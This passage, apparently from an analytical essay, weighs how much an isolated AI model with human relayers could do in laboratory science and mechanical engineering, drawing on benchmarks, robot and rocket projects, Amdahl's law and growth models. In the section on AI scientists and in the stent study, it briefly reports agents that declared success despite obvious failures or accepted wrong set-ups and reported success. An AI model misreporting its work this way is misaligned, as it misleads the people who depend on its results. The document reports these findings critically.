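None of these projects ran the same task both with the model in control and with people relaying its instructions. The comparison between tubes and plates in the Ginkgo project comes closest, but the vessels differed as well as who or what handled them. A fair test would use the same model, robots and budget, and change only whether a person had to transfer each file. Without such a test, the best guide is how often each model needed something from the laboratory.

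| Project | Requests to the laboratory | Effect of having a person carry each one |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | Three experiments in under two and a half months | None, since people already did this |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | 480 plates in six months, or two to three a day | A few minutes added to a 20-hour wait |
| Toronto agent | One sample every 39 minutes overnight | Someone has to stay up, or the model has to order several at once |

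For Ginkgo, the robots made a large difference, but the live connection between GPT-5 and the robots probably made very little. If a person took ten minutes to transfer a file from GPT-5 to the robots, that would add less than 1% to a 20-hour incubation. GPT-5 also designed the plates in batches over six rounds, so a person could have transferred the designs for many plates at once.

Paying someone to do this would not add much to the budget either. Smith and colleagues say that most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory comes from ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff. An isolated model could therefore have taken part in a very similar project if a Ginkgo employee had loaded its orders and brought back the results.

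The Toronto agent benefited more from its connection, because a ten-minute trip would have lengthened each 39-minute cycle by about a quarter, and the instrument would have stood idle whenever the person went home. But a researcher could easily avoid these delays by starting all 28 mixtures one afternoon and giving the model the results the next day. At the same pace, the whole set takes about 18 hours. Some of the measurements would be unnecessary, which matters more if each one uses up a rare sample or an expensive hour on a shared machine.

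A few experiments need decisions within seconds, too quickly for a person to relay them, but a small program beside the instrument can often make them. Xu and colleagues describe PIXL, an instrument on the Perseverance rover that recognises interesting spots in Martian rock and spends longer measuring them. Instructions from Earth would arrive too late, so its designers put the decision rule on the rover. An isolated model could help write such a rule in advance. This works less well when the right response is hard to foresee, and a powerful model in direct control would then have a real advantage.

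*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* quotes a comparison by Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial provider of automated laboratory services, in which a customer using its full capacity can process 46,620 samples a year, about five times the 8,880 in a traditional laboratory. The company has a commercial interest in this comparison. Any customer can submit the orders, so the advantage comes from the automated laboratory and doesn't depend on an AI model being connected to it.

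### Unwritten skill and uncaught errors

Robots can repeat a procedure more consistently than tired people, and their software records the settings. Both should make experiments easier to reproduce. But a record of a command doesn't prove that the machine carried it out. Xu and colleagues distinguish between the conditions a system ordered, those that occurred, and those the instruments measured. If a needle draws up air instead of liquid, the log may still show that the needle delivered the sample.

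The Toronto agent detected such failures in the data. A technician at the bench might have seen them happen, but a cloud laboratory's customer could find it hard to learn what went wrong. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* mentions this as a drawback of renting a cloud laboratory, and adds that technicians still do tasks too awkward to automate.

Automatic checks are good at catching orders that can't or mustn't run, but much worse at recognising a pointless experiment. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws. One would have overfilled the wells, and the team added a rule to the software to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the test wells. The robots could mix those, so the software let the order through. A biochemist reading the list would probably have noticed that it contained nothing to make a protein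 from.

Nobody can review 36,000 mixtures with equal care, and people make arithmetic mistakes too. Software should probably check every order, while people review a sample, unusual requests and any result that the team plans to rely on. This works the same way whether or not the model has a live connection.

Both arrangements still require practical skill. In Robin's case, researchers turned a rough outline into a procedure that worked with their cells. At Ginkgo, staff had to find out why the ingredients weren't behaving as expected. Sisson reports that the A-Lab's team once attached a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could press its start button. A model that sends instructions over a network doesn't automatically acquire such knowledge, so someone or something at the bench has to notice problems and report them to it.

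### Whether AI scientists can work alone

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that AI systems are already useful partners, but they argue that the way developers train these systems makes them unsuited to doing natural science alone. They think larger models and more tools won't be enough to fix this.

Bisht and colleagues base part of their argument on what scientists leave out of their papers, such as which suppliers' powders are unreliable, when a curve looks too clean and which attempts failed. A model asked to find a better battery material may therefore recommend a family of compounds that several laboratories have tried and abandoned without reporting it. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues as evidence that failures are valuable. In that study, a model that had learned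 from unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did.

They also argue that training models to give answers people like makes the models' ideas more conventional. In their experiment, 12 leading models from four providers tended to converge on similar hypotheses. They also say that models too rarely revise their beliefs when a result contradicts what they expected. Their example of what could be lost is Dan Shechtman's 1982 discovery of quasicrystals. He saw a diffraction pattern that the accepted theory ruled out, and they think a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed it.

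This last example is speculative, because nobody has tested a modern model on the evidence Shechtman had. The claim about changing one's mind has better support. In TwinLab-Bench, the test with simulated laboratories, agents often accepted an explanation without testing the alternatives. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, saw related problems when they asked AI agents to carry out four machine learning projects, three of which failed. When an experiment ran into technical trouble, the agents tended to replace the planned method with a simpler one, and sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. All the work took place on computers, so a laboratory connection would not have helped. The models date from 2025, though, and newer ones may do better.

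People who build these systems are more optimistic than Bisht and colleagues. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King argues that machines can already perform the individual parts of science and that the remaining problem is integrating them. He thinks progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule. Smith and colleagues also expect autonomous experiments to increasingly replace traditional laboratory work within a few years, freeing scientists for harder problems.

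King agrees that people are still better at practical laboratory work and at recognising which questions are important. The two sides disagree mainly about whether more integration will close that gap or whether developers have to change how they train the models.

Automated laboratories may help supply the failed experiments that papers leave out. Ginkgo's robots produced almost 150,000 data points, and most of the mixtures they tested were worse than the best ones. A model could learn from all the bad mixtures, even though journal editors would have little interest in each one. The laboratory also recorded errors in handling liquids, which are part of the practical knowledge missing from papers. But it doesn't record everything a chemist notices, and data about one protein may be of little use in battery research.

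Bisht and colleagues' objection is a reason to keep skilled people involved, but not to give a model the internet. As they point out, searching can't retrieve knowledge that nobody has written down. An isolated model might even learn more of this knowledge than a connected one if a good chemist carries out its proposals and reports what went wrong as well as the final number.

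## Designing and making things: CAD, machine tools, 3D printers and robots

Engineers also exchange designs as files, until someone has to make one in metal or plastic. Suppose a small factory wants an aluminium bracket to hold a 5 kg pump 100 mm out from a machine's frame. Computer-aided design (CAD) software produces a digital model of the bracket. A computer numerical control (CNC) machine can then cut the bracket from a block by following a list of moves, usually written in a language called G-code.

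| Step | What happens | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Someone states the load, the bolt positions and the space available | A person who knows the machine |
| CAD model | Software builds the three-dimensional shape | A closed computer |
| Simulation | Software estimates stress and bending | A closed computer |
| Tool path | Software works out the cutter's moves | A closed computer and a list of the workshop's cutters and clamps |
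| Cutting | A machinist clamps the block and starts the program | A person who carries the file across |
| Inspection | Someone measures the holes and bolts on the pump | A person who types in the results |
| Redesign | The model corrects the design | A closed computer |

No step needs a live internet connection, though one could be useful for checking the current price of aluminium. Direct control of the CNC machine would save the machinist a little time, but the machinist would still have to clamp the block.

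A rough calculation shows how much the first step matters. Treat the bracket as a flat plate of width b = 40 mm and thickness h = 5 mm, fixed at one end. The pump's weight F is about 49 newtons, acting at a distance L = 100 mm. The greatest stress is

σ = 6FL / (bh²) ≈ 29 N/mm²,

roughly a tenth of what a common aluminium alloy can take before it bends permanently. With a stiffness E of 70,000 N/mm², the end of the plate sags by

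δ = 4FL³ / (Ebh³) ≈ 0.56 mm.

So far the bracket looks safe. But a weight on a support that sags this much naturally bounces about (1/2π)√(g/δ) ≈ 21 times a second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and δ is the sag. A pump running at 1,260 revolutions a minute would shake the bracket at that rate, and it might eventually crack. If the request left out the pump's speed, the model has to get it from the mechanic, who can give it in one sentence.

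### From a description to a CAD model

In parametric CAD, the file stores the steps and dimensions that produce a shape, so an engineer can change a part's thickness and the software rebuilds the rest. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 100 parametric CAD tasks. Chen, Xia and Mao all work for a company that develops AI for CAD. The agents used FreeCAD, a free program that runs offline.

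A separate program compared each result with a reference part. It scored the shape (g) and the named dimensions (s) from 0 to 1 and combined the scores as 2gs/(g + s), so a part with the right shape still scores 0 if its dimension score is 0. The best average was 85% for rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing, 55% for working from a written description, and 44% for building a part and then a modified version. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall average, 61%.

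These scores are averages of partial credit, so 61% doesn't mean that 61 of the 100 parts were usable. The marking can also be harsh, because a part with a long specification scores zero if it has ten dimensions that are wrong or that the checker can't find. Nine of the 13 systems scored zero on a trussed plate with 86 dimensions, while Claude Fable 5.1 reproduced it almost perfectly.

Progress on drawings has been fast. The previous version of Opus averaged 63% on them with the same agent software. The work is also cheap. GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 57% overall, took about 14 minutes and cost about three dollars per task.

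*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight older AI models, giving them one attempt at each part. Of the 1,030 CAD programs that ran and produced a valid solid, 58% still broke at least one stated requirement for engineering or manufacture. In one part, a setting that should have changed only the radius of a flange also moved the circle of bolt holes and the base of a cone. The part worked at the original setting, but at the smallest radius its stress was three times that of the reference part.

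Moving mechanisms are even harder to design, because they can jam even when every part is correct. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents design 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, locks and alarm clocks, and judged the designs in a physics simulator. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra did with different kinds of help.

| What the agent had | Mechanisms that worked, out of 46 |
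|---|---|
| The requirements, and whatever tests it wrote itself | 1 |
| A physics simulator as well | 8 |
| Tests of every function, reporting only pass or fail | 0 |
| The same tests, reporting what went wrong | 22 |
| The same detailed tests, but no ability to look at images | 20 |

The zero is partly due to Astra handing in some unfinished work. But Grok 4.6 also did much worse when it received only pass-or-fail results, completing 8 mechanisms instead of 19. An agent can use a message that a latch missed its slot to work out what to reshape, much as it can use an error message from Lean to find the faulty line of a proof.

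The simulator alone helped less because the agents often tested the wrong things. For one alarm clock, Astra tested the ticking mechanism and the striker separately, but in the assembled clock the hour wheel ran into the alarm lever. All four models that Zhang and colleagues tested were weakest on mechanisms that depend on contact, where parts catch, slide, lock or let go.

### Writing the cutter's moves

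Before a machine can cut the bracket from a CAD model, someone has to decide which sides to cut from, which cutters to use and in what order, and then calculate thousands of moves. *MillBill* (2026) describes a system in which a language model revises a standard machining plan, and conventional software calculates every move, simulates the cut and reports errors for the next attempt. Its developers compared it on 100 parts with agents that had to write their own geometry code.

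| System | Surface within 0.1 mm of the design |
|---|---|
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B, running locally | 97.4% |
| MillBill's standard plan, with no language model | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% |

Qwen's own programs left the parts worse than the uncut blocks, which scored 10.6%. Inside MillBill, the same model did better than Astra working alone, but almost entirely because of the conventional software. The comparison was also a little unfair to Astra and Opus, which got no feedback on their programs. They mainly made mistakes when calculating coordinates after turning the part on its side and when allowing for the size of the tool.

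This is encouraging for an isolated model because the best system in the test ran on local computers, which also suits a company that doesn't want to send its designs to anyone else. But the test only simulated the cutting. A part can have 97% of its surface in the right place and still be scrap because one bolt hole is wrong. The simulation also left out clamps, vibration, wear and the bending of the cutter, and it accepted six parts that were too long for a typical machine. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out that even a correct program can cause a collision if someone has changed the clamps or used a different size of block. A machinist, or a camera with software, therefore needs to check the set-up before the machine starts.

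### How far to trust a simulation

Engineers can reasonably trust a stress calculation for a solid piece of a well-known alloy if they have described the load correctly. Such calculations can support large redesigns. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent to redesign. A stent is a mesh tube that a surgeon expands inside a blood vessel, which strains the bends in the mesh. Astra could change about 1,650 values in the CAD model but could run only 15 simulations, each lasting around two hours.

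With 15 simulations and $19 of model use, Astra lowered the main measure of strain in a stent design by 32%. A commercial shape optimiser given the same number of simulations lowered it by about 10% and then stopped improving. When the researchers secretly shuffled the strain figures between bends, Astra predicted the highest strain where the false figures put it, which shows that it was using the results and not just prior information about stents.

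Starostina and colleagues then tested an earlier design by Astra in a more complete simulation, which included squeezing the stent onto its balloon and damage to the metal. The design, which nobody has built, was 25% better than the original in the simple simulation and still 14% better in the more complete one. Much of the gain had therefore depended on what the simple simulation left out. A person also had to write the simulation set-up, because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

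A design like the bracket's can fail even when its calculations are correct. Suppose two 6 mm bolts go through 6.6 mm holes in the bracket into threaded holes in the frame. Each bolt can sit up to 0.3 mm off centre, so the bracket fits if its hole spacing is within 0.6 mm of the frame's. If someone drilled the frame by hand and the spacing is 1 mm out, the bracket won't go on. A simulation based on the drawing of the frame would show a perfect fit, but measuring the frame with callipers would reveal the problem in ten seconds.

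Wear and materials cause similar problems. A cutter that has lost 0.03 mm from its radius leaves that much extra metal on every wall. A 3D-printed bracket tends to be weaker when the load pulls its layers apart, and how much weaker depends on the printer and the plastic. Friction changes with dust, oil and how tightly someone assembled the parts. Software can include all these effects, but it needs measurements of them.

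### Robots that people built and tested

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested AI designs by physically building them, which most of these evaluations don't do. Four AI agents designed small robots from toy-style bricks, motors and at most one kind of 3D-printed part. Each robot had to cross an obstacle such as a wall, a gap or a rope, at one of three levels of difficulty. The agents tested their designs in a simulator, and people built the successful ones by hand and ran them on a real course. Building the 135 robots took about 240 hours.

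The first simulator used published data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in simulation, but none of them crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted out of contact. To improve the simulator, Claude Opus 5.5 asked for simple measurements, such as how much twisting force a friction pin can resist, which was 4.5 newton-millimetres instead of the assumed 24.5. It also compared videos of the failures with the simulated runs and added missing effects.

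With the improved simulator, 66% of the designs that passed in it also worked on the real course. The figure was 73% at the two easier levels and 42% at the hardest. The agents then watched videos of their robots' failures and redesigned the robots once, which raised the 73% to 93%. One robot's spoked wheels had spun uselessly against a ridge. Opus lowered the friction in its simulator until the simulated robot failed in the same way, then replaced the wheels with a different mechanism that crossed the ridge.

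At the easier levels, most designs worked on the first physical build, and most of the rest worked on the second. A factory would want a стricter test, because a robot needed to cross only once in up to three tries, and redesigned robots were retested on the same obstacle they had failed to cross. The agents also did badly when a single robot had to cross all ten obstacles, with the best crossing six on the real course.

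The agents ran 16,427 simulations, about 120 for each robot that people built. Like the Lean checks, these were too frequent for a person to relay. The physical tests were far fewer and slower. The agents did not control any machines in the workshop, and people took about 80 minutes to assemble a typical robot, which had 114 pieces.

### Four rockets and some 3D prints

In May 2026, a group at Carnegie Mellon University launched four rockets that an AI system had largely designed. *RocketSmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that chose dimensions, ran flight simulations, wrote the CAD models and prepared the files for 3D printing. The rockets were 80 to 115 cm long and used motors bought from a supplier. People chose the motors, printed and assembled the parts, and adjusted pieces that didn't fit.

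A rocket flies straight if its centre of gravity is far enough ahead of its centre of pressure, the point where the sideways forces of the air effectively act. Designers divide the distance between the two by the rocket's diameter, and Pak and colleagues aimed for a ratio between about 1 and 1.25. The agents could calculate this ratio from the shape and estimated weight of each part. People then weighed the printed parts and corrected the estimates. The four finished rockets had ratios between 1.26 and 1.63, and all of them flew stably.

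The four rockets were less successful on the way down. In one, the charge that pushes out the parachute split the printed body. In another, the nose section failed to separate and the rocket hit the ground at high speed. The other two could have flown again. Each rocket was the first physical version of its design, although one was the 38th version in software. Two of the four designs would have needed at least a second physical version.

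The two rockets that carried altimeters reached 276 metres instead of a predicted 339, and 479 instead of 570. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026) uses these heights to estimate each rocket's drag coefficient, which is proportional to air resistance and is typically 0.4 to 0.5 for smooth commercial rockets. If drag caused the whole shortfall, the coefficient would be 0.84 for one rocket and 0.76 for the other. The rough surface of printed plastic may partly explain these high values, but so could errors in weight or the weather. Whatever the cause, the team can put the new number into the simulator and see whether it predicts the next flight better.

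Language models can also choose the settings for a 3D printer, but they make practical mistakes. In *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI* (2026), ChatGPT's settings left an overhanging section without support, and the plastic curled. Feedback from real prints helps here too. *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the share of prints suitable for their purpose rose from 67% to 92% after the system learned from six failures. All six came from two test cases that the system then tried again, so the improvement may not carry over to new parts.

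Sometimes a direct connection to the printer is useful. A system called LLM-3D Print looked at a photograph of each new layer and changed the settings during the print. According to *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (2026), one sample printed with the system held five times the load of its counterpart printed without it. A part may have hundreds of layers, too many for a person to pass each photograph to the AI, but a small monitoring model on the printer's computer could do the job, like the decision rule on the Mars rover.

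### Who or what does the handling

Somebody still has to load the metal, tighten the clamps and bolt on the pump. If people do this work, an isolated model can contribute designs without any robots. Robots matter for the production claim when there is more work than people can do or when hiring them costs too much.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, thinks capable AI would quickly make robots far more useful. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that control, rather than hardware, has held robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but someone had to program every movement in advance, at great cost. Machines can do skilled work when a person controls them remotely, and people have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s. Even simple grippers can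 do a lot under good control. Some amputees, for example, farm and weld with a prosthesis made of two rigid fingers on a cable.

Binder notes that language models can already direct robot arms and fly drones, and that other AI systems, trained on recordings of people operating robots, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Large models are generally too slow to control each finger movement, so a smaller, faster model does that. An isolated model could help write or train this smaller model for people to install.

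Binder also expects robots to be cheap. In his example, a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. That holds if the robot works 168 hours a week as fast as a person and costs nothing to run. If it replaces one person working 40 hours a week, it saves $1,200 a week and pays for itself in 25 weeks. That would still be an excellent investment if the robot can do the job.

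It is uncertain whether AI can control robots well enough to do delicate work. A robot may need a huge number of attempts to learn a delicate task, and real machines are slow and break things, so developers would like to train them in simulation. But simulators are still too inaccurate for many kinds of handling. They have particular trouble with contact and with things that bend, such as cloth and cables. People still assemble most car wiring by hand. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says that human skill also depends on a sense of touch that current robots barely have. A person steering a remote arm can sometimes make up for the lack of touch with experience and patience, but that doesn't mean software will soon be able to.

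Binder answers that factories can avoid copying human hands by fixing tools directly to robot arms and redesigning products so that machines can assemble them. This is convincing for a new factory that makes brackets, but less so for repairing an old machine with a bolt hidden behind a pipe.

The simulators may improve too. Building a better one is mostly programming and physics, which a model can do on a closed computer if somebody supplies the measurements. Opus did this on a small scale for the brick robots, using bench tests and a few dozen videos. Simulating rubber seals, tangled cables and worn threads will require many more measurements, some of which robots could eventually collect.

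## How far faster thinking alone speeds up research and growth

Collecting those measurements takes time, and a model that thinks faster doesn't make a rubber seal wear out sooner. How much this matters depends on the share of a project's time spent thinking.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while the other steps take as long as before. The whole project then becomes

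1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

Suppose the drug team's project takes 100 weeks, with 60 spent reading, planning and analysing data and 40 spent making and testing compounds, so p is 0.6. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast cuts the 60 weeks to 0.6, but the 40 weeks in the laboratory remain. The project now takes 40.6 weeks, which is about 2.5 times faster. Thinking 1,000 times as fast would save only about half a week more.

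If automation also makes the laboratory steps five times faster, the 40 weeks become 8, the project takes 8.6 weeks, and the total speed-up is about 11.6 times. Without the faster thinking, the same automation would cut the project only from 100 weeks to 68. The best quantitative case for connecting AI to laboratories is that fast laboratories become much more valuable once thinking is fast, because almost all the remaining time is laboratory time.

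But it is a better argument for fast laboratories than for live connections. Suppose the model and the robots exchange files 100 times during the project and a person carries each one. At ten minutes a trip, this adds about 17 hours, and the project is still 11.5 times faster than originally. If the carrier works office hours and each file waits 12 hours on average, the trips add seven weeks and the speed-up drops to 6.4 times. The team could hire a night shift. It could also combine the work into ten larger batches, which would bring the speed-up back to 10.7 times. A live connection saves the most time when a project needs many short experiments and each depends on the result of the last.

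The share of a project spent thinking, p, also varies widely. If a mathematician spends 99% of a project thinking, thinking 100 times as fast makes the whole project about 50 times as fast. If thinking takes up only 10% of a clinical trial, the same speedup makes the trial about 1.1 times as fast.

### A three-year project in biomedicine

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* for a hypothetical 36-month project, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months were for biological processes that nobody can speed up, such as tumour growth.

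| | Laboratory work at the old speed | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at the old speed | 36 months | 27.4 months |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 12.2 months | 3.6 months |

Faster thinking alone makes the project about three times faster, and both improvements together make it ten times faster. The project then takes 3.6 months, including the three fixed months. Even if the thinking and the robots' work were instant, those three months would limit the speedup to 12 times.

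The factors of 100 and 25 are guesses based on the upper range of published speed-ups, most of them for single tasks. For example, the AI system PaperQA2 wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Writing an article that quickly doesn't mean an AI could design a good experiment 100 times as fast. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior researchers about projects they had led. Seven thought these factors were too high for coming up with hypotheses, and all seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought they were too high for that as well.

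The eight researchers estimated that cognitive work took 73% of their projects' time, but this figure includes a lot of waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except running the experiments as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication. They cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. An AI that writes a paper in a minute would still have to wait for the reviews. The share of time that faster thinking can shorten is therefore probably well below 73%, unless journals and ethics committees also use AI or the research is done by a company that doesn't need to publish.

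### Ways round the limit

The 40 weeks of laboratory work in the drug project can also be reduced. The table gives illustrative examples of four ways to do this, assuming that thinking is already 100 times faster.

| Change | Example | Effect on the formula | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments better | Half as many rounds of experiments | 1 − p falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and p/s stays the same | 4.9× |
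| Running experiments in parallel | Half the laboratory work runs four at a time | 1 − p falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and p/s stays the same | 3.9× |
| Replacing experiments with simulations | Half the laboratory work moves to a computer | p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 4.8× |
| Building new instruments | Every measurement is five times faster | 1 − p is divided by 5 | 11.6× |

Choosing better experiments saves time only if it reduces the number of rounds of testing. If a larger share of protein designs work, a team might test 26 of them instead of thousands. That saves a lot of money, but if a robot can test thousands at once, the team waits just as long for the results.

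Experiments can't run in parallel if each depends on the result of the last. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples at a time and did 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a chemist who needs half a day for each. If every experiment had depended on the previous result, the system could have done only one at a time. Assuming all 16 places were full throughout the original run, the same work would then have taken about 128 days, making the system less than three times as fast as the chemist.

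The simulation example assumes that the computer does its share 100 times as fast as the laboratory did, and that the team can trust the results. New instruments can help even when experiments have to be done one after another, because they shorten each step.

These methods can also be combined. Running half as many rounds on instruments five times faster would leave four weeks of laboratory work and make the whole project about 22 times faster. An isolated model could choose the experiments, write the simulations and design the instruments, but people would have to build the instruments and staff the parallel experiments.

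### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei approaches the same problem by asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much additional intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five factors that could limit even a very intelligent AI:

- **Speed of the outside world:** cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones.
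- **Need for data:** particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity:** nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and a powerful AI would do only slightly better.
- **Human constraints:** clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits.
- **Physical laws:** nothing travels faster than light, for example.

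Amodei thinks these factors will hold powerful AI back at first, but that intelligence "increasingly routes around" most of them, with the exception of physical laws. An AI could invent a test on cells that replaces one on live animals, help build a bigger particle accelerator or suggest a better system for clinical trials. In terms of the formula, he expects 1 − p to shrink over the years.

His main evidence is that a few discoveries, perhaps one major discovery a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Many of them are tools for measuring or changing living things. He argues that scientists could often have made them sooner. They had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that they lacked insight more than equipment. However, biologists didn't show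 experimentally that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, so it is unclear how many of those years better thinking alone would have saved.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because experiments and new equipment take a certain amount of time and need several attempts. But he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. These views are compatible because parallel projects can produce many more discoveries without much shortening any single series of experiments.

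He similarly argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls roughly with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many patients. He points out that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months. An AI that designs a better drug can therefore shorten the trial even if it has no connection to the clinic, though checking a treatment's safety at ten years would still take a decade.

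*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also arrives at a tenfold limit, but for a different reason. It assumes that 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% consists of insights that have to come one after another. By Amdahl's law, research would then become 10 times as fast only if the routine work took no time. With the tenfold speed-up of routine work that the paper considers plausible, research would be 5.3 times as fast. The paper treats insight as the slow part, but an AI that thinks 100 times as fast would presumably reach each insight sooner and then wait for experiments.

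Others think Amodei is too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace*, one commenter objects that AI systems may become far more intelligent than the best humans, and doubts that anyone can be confident the bottlenecks are unavoidable. Another suggests that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei addresses part of this in a footnote to his essay. He accepts that AI will probably help create better AI, but expects the same limiting factors to reduce the effect.

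More detailed estimates could help settle this. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that almost nobody has worked out how long a particular technology would take to develop, even with abundant AI workers. It proposes that researchers choose one technology, state what the AI can do and what physical equipment it has, and estimate the time needed. Comparing estimates for a connected model and an isolated model with human helpers would show how much time the connection saves.

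### Why returns to intelligence may level off

Economists ask a similar question about whole economies. They often describe production with a constant-elasticity function, such as

Y = [aP^ρ + (1 − a)I^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Y is output, P is physical capacity (machines and people doing physical work), I is intelligence and a is the weight on the physical side. The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is below 1 the inputs are complements, like a recipe and an oven, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. When σ is above 1 they are substitutes.

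The table shows how much output rises when intelligence increases and physical capacity stays the same, assuming both start at 1 and a is 0.4.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the intelligence | Output with 10,000 times the intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 0.6 | 3.6× | 3.9× |
| 1 | 16× | 250× |
| 1.33 | 28× | 1,700× |
| 10 | 57× | 5,700× |

The figure in the first row is 2.5, the same as for the drug project, because the function becomes the speed-up formula when σ is 0.5. Raising σ from 0.6 to 1.33 removes the ceiling, so the forecast depends mostly on σ, which is hard to measure.

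Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, each with its own equipment and workers, and allow AI to take over every task in the intelligence sector. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors, at 0.6. They reason that intelligence makes physical work less wasteful, but has nothing left to improve once the waste is gone. In one simulation, AI takes over all the intelligence tasks within five years while the amount of AI doubles every six months. Wages rise quickly and then level off, because output approaches a ceiling set by physical capacity. When they raise σ to 1.33, wages dip before automation is complete, but afterwards can keep growing without limit as AI expands.

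Nobody has measured σ between these two sectors directly, so Kording and Marinescu borrowed 0.6 from studies of how easily American factories replace workers with machines. They add that information technology contributed at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computers were improving exponentially. This is reasonable evidence against an immediate explosion in growth. But those computers were mostly tools for human thinkers, and an AI that can do the thinking itself may have a different effect.

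The ceiling also holds only while physical capacity stays fixed. If people follow an AI's designs and build ten times as many machines and robots, the ceiling becomes ten times higher. The equations don't require a live connection between the AI and those machines, because an isolated model's answers count as intelligence too.

### Which research tasks AI can take over

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models a research project as many separate tasks. In his model, progress depends on how much of the research AI can do, how good it is at those tasks and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. The number θ measures how strongly they do so, and plays the same role as ρ. An earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields put θ at about −1 for the typical field, which makes the tasks strong complements. That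 study compared human teams, so the figure may not apply to AI.

Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and always spends it in the best way. Suppose machines of all kinds account for a third of its spending and suddenly become infinitely productive. With θ = −1, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

(1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25.

One factor of 1.5 comes from removing the delays that the machine tasks caused, and the other comes from putting the money saved into everything else. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, and instruments such as microscopes do the rest as before, the gain is 1.44 times, even if the AI is infinitely intelligent.

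The results are very different when AI also takes over work that people do now. If h is the share of current human research tasks that people still perform, infinitely productive machines raise the rate of progress by

(2h/3)^(−2).

Progress speeds up by a factor of 4 when AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, 9 when it takes over half, and 225 when it takes over 90%. A factor of 10 requires AI to take over about 53%. If people have to keep doing more than about 47% of the tasks, even millions of AI geniuses can't speed up progress tenfold.

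Jones gives everyday evidence for such bottlenecks. Inverting the large matrices used in modern economics would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much. He expects superintelligence to help enormously in mathematics and software, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics.

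His results favour giving AI a wide range of tasks over making it better at a few, which is another argument for laboratory robots. But many of the tasks people do in a laboratory, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, are cognitive, and an isolated model can take those over. The outcome for a particular field depends on how many tasks remain.

### Automating work that people can do remotely

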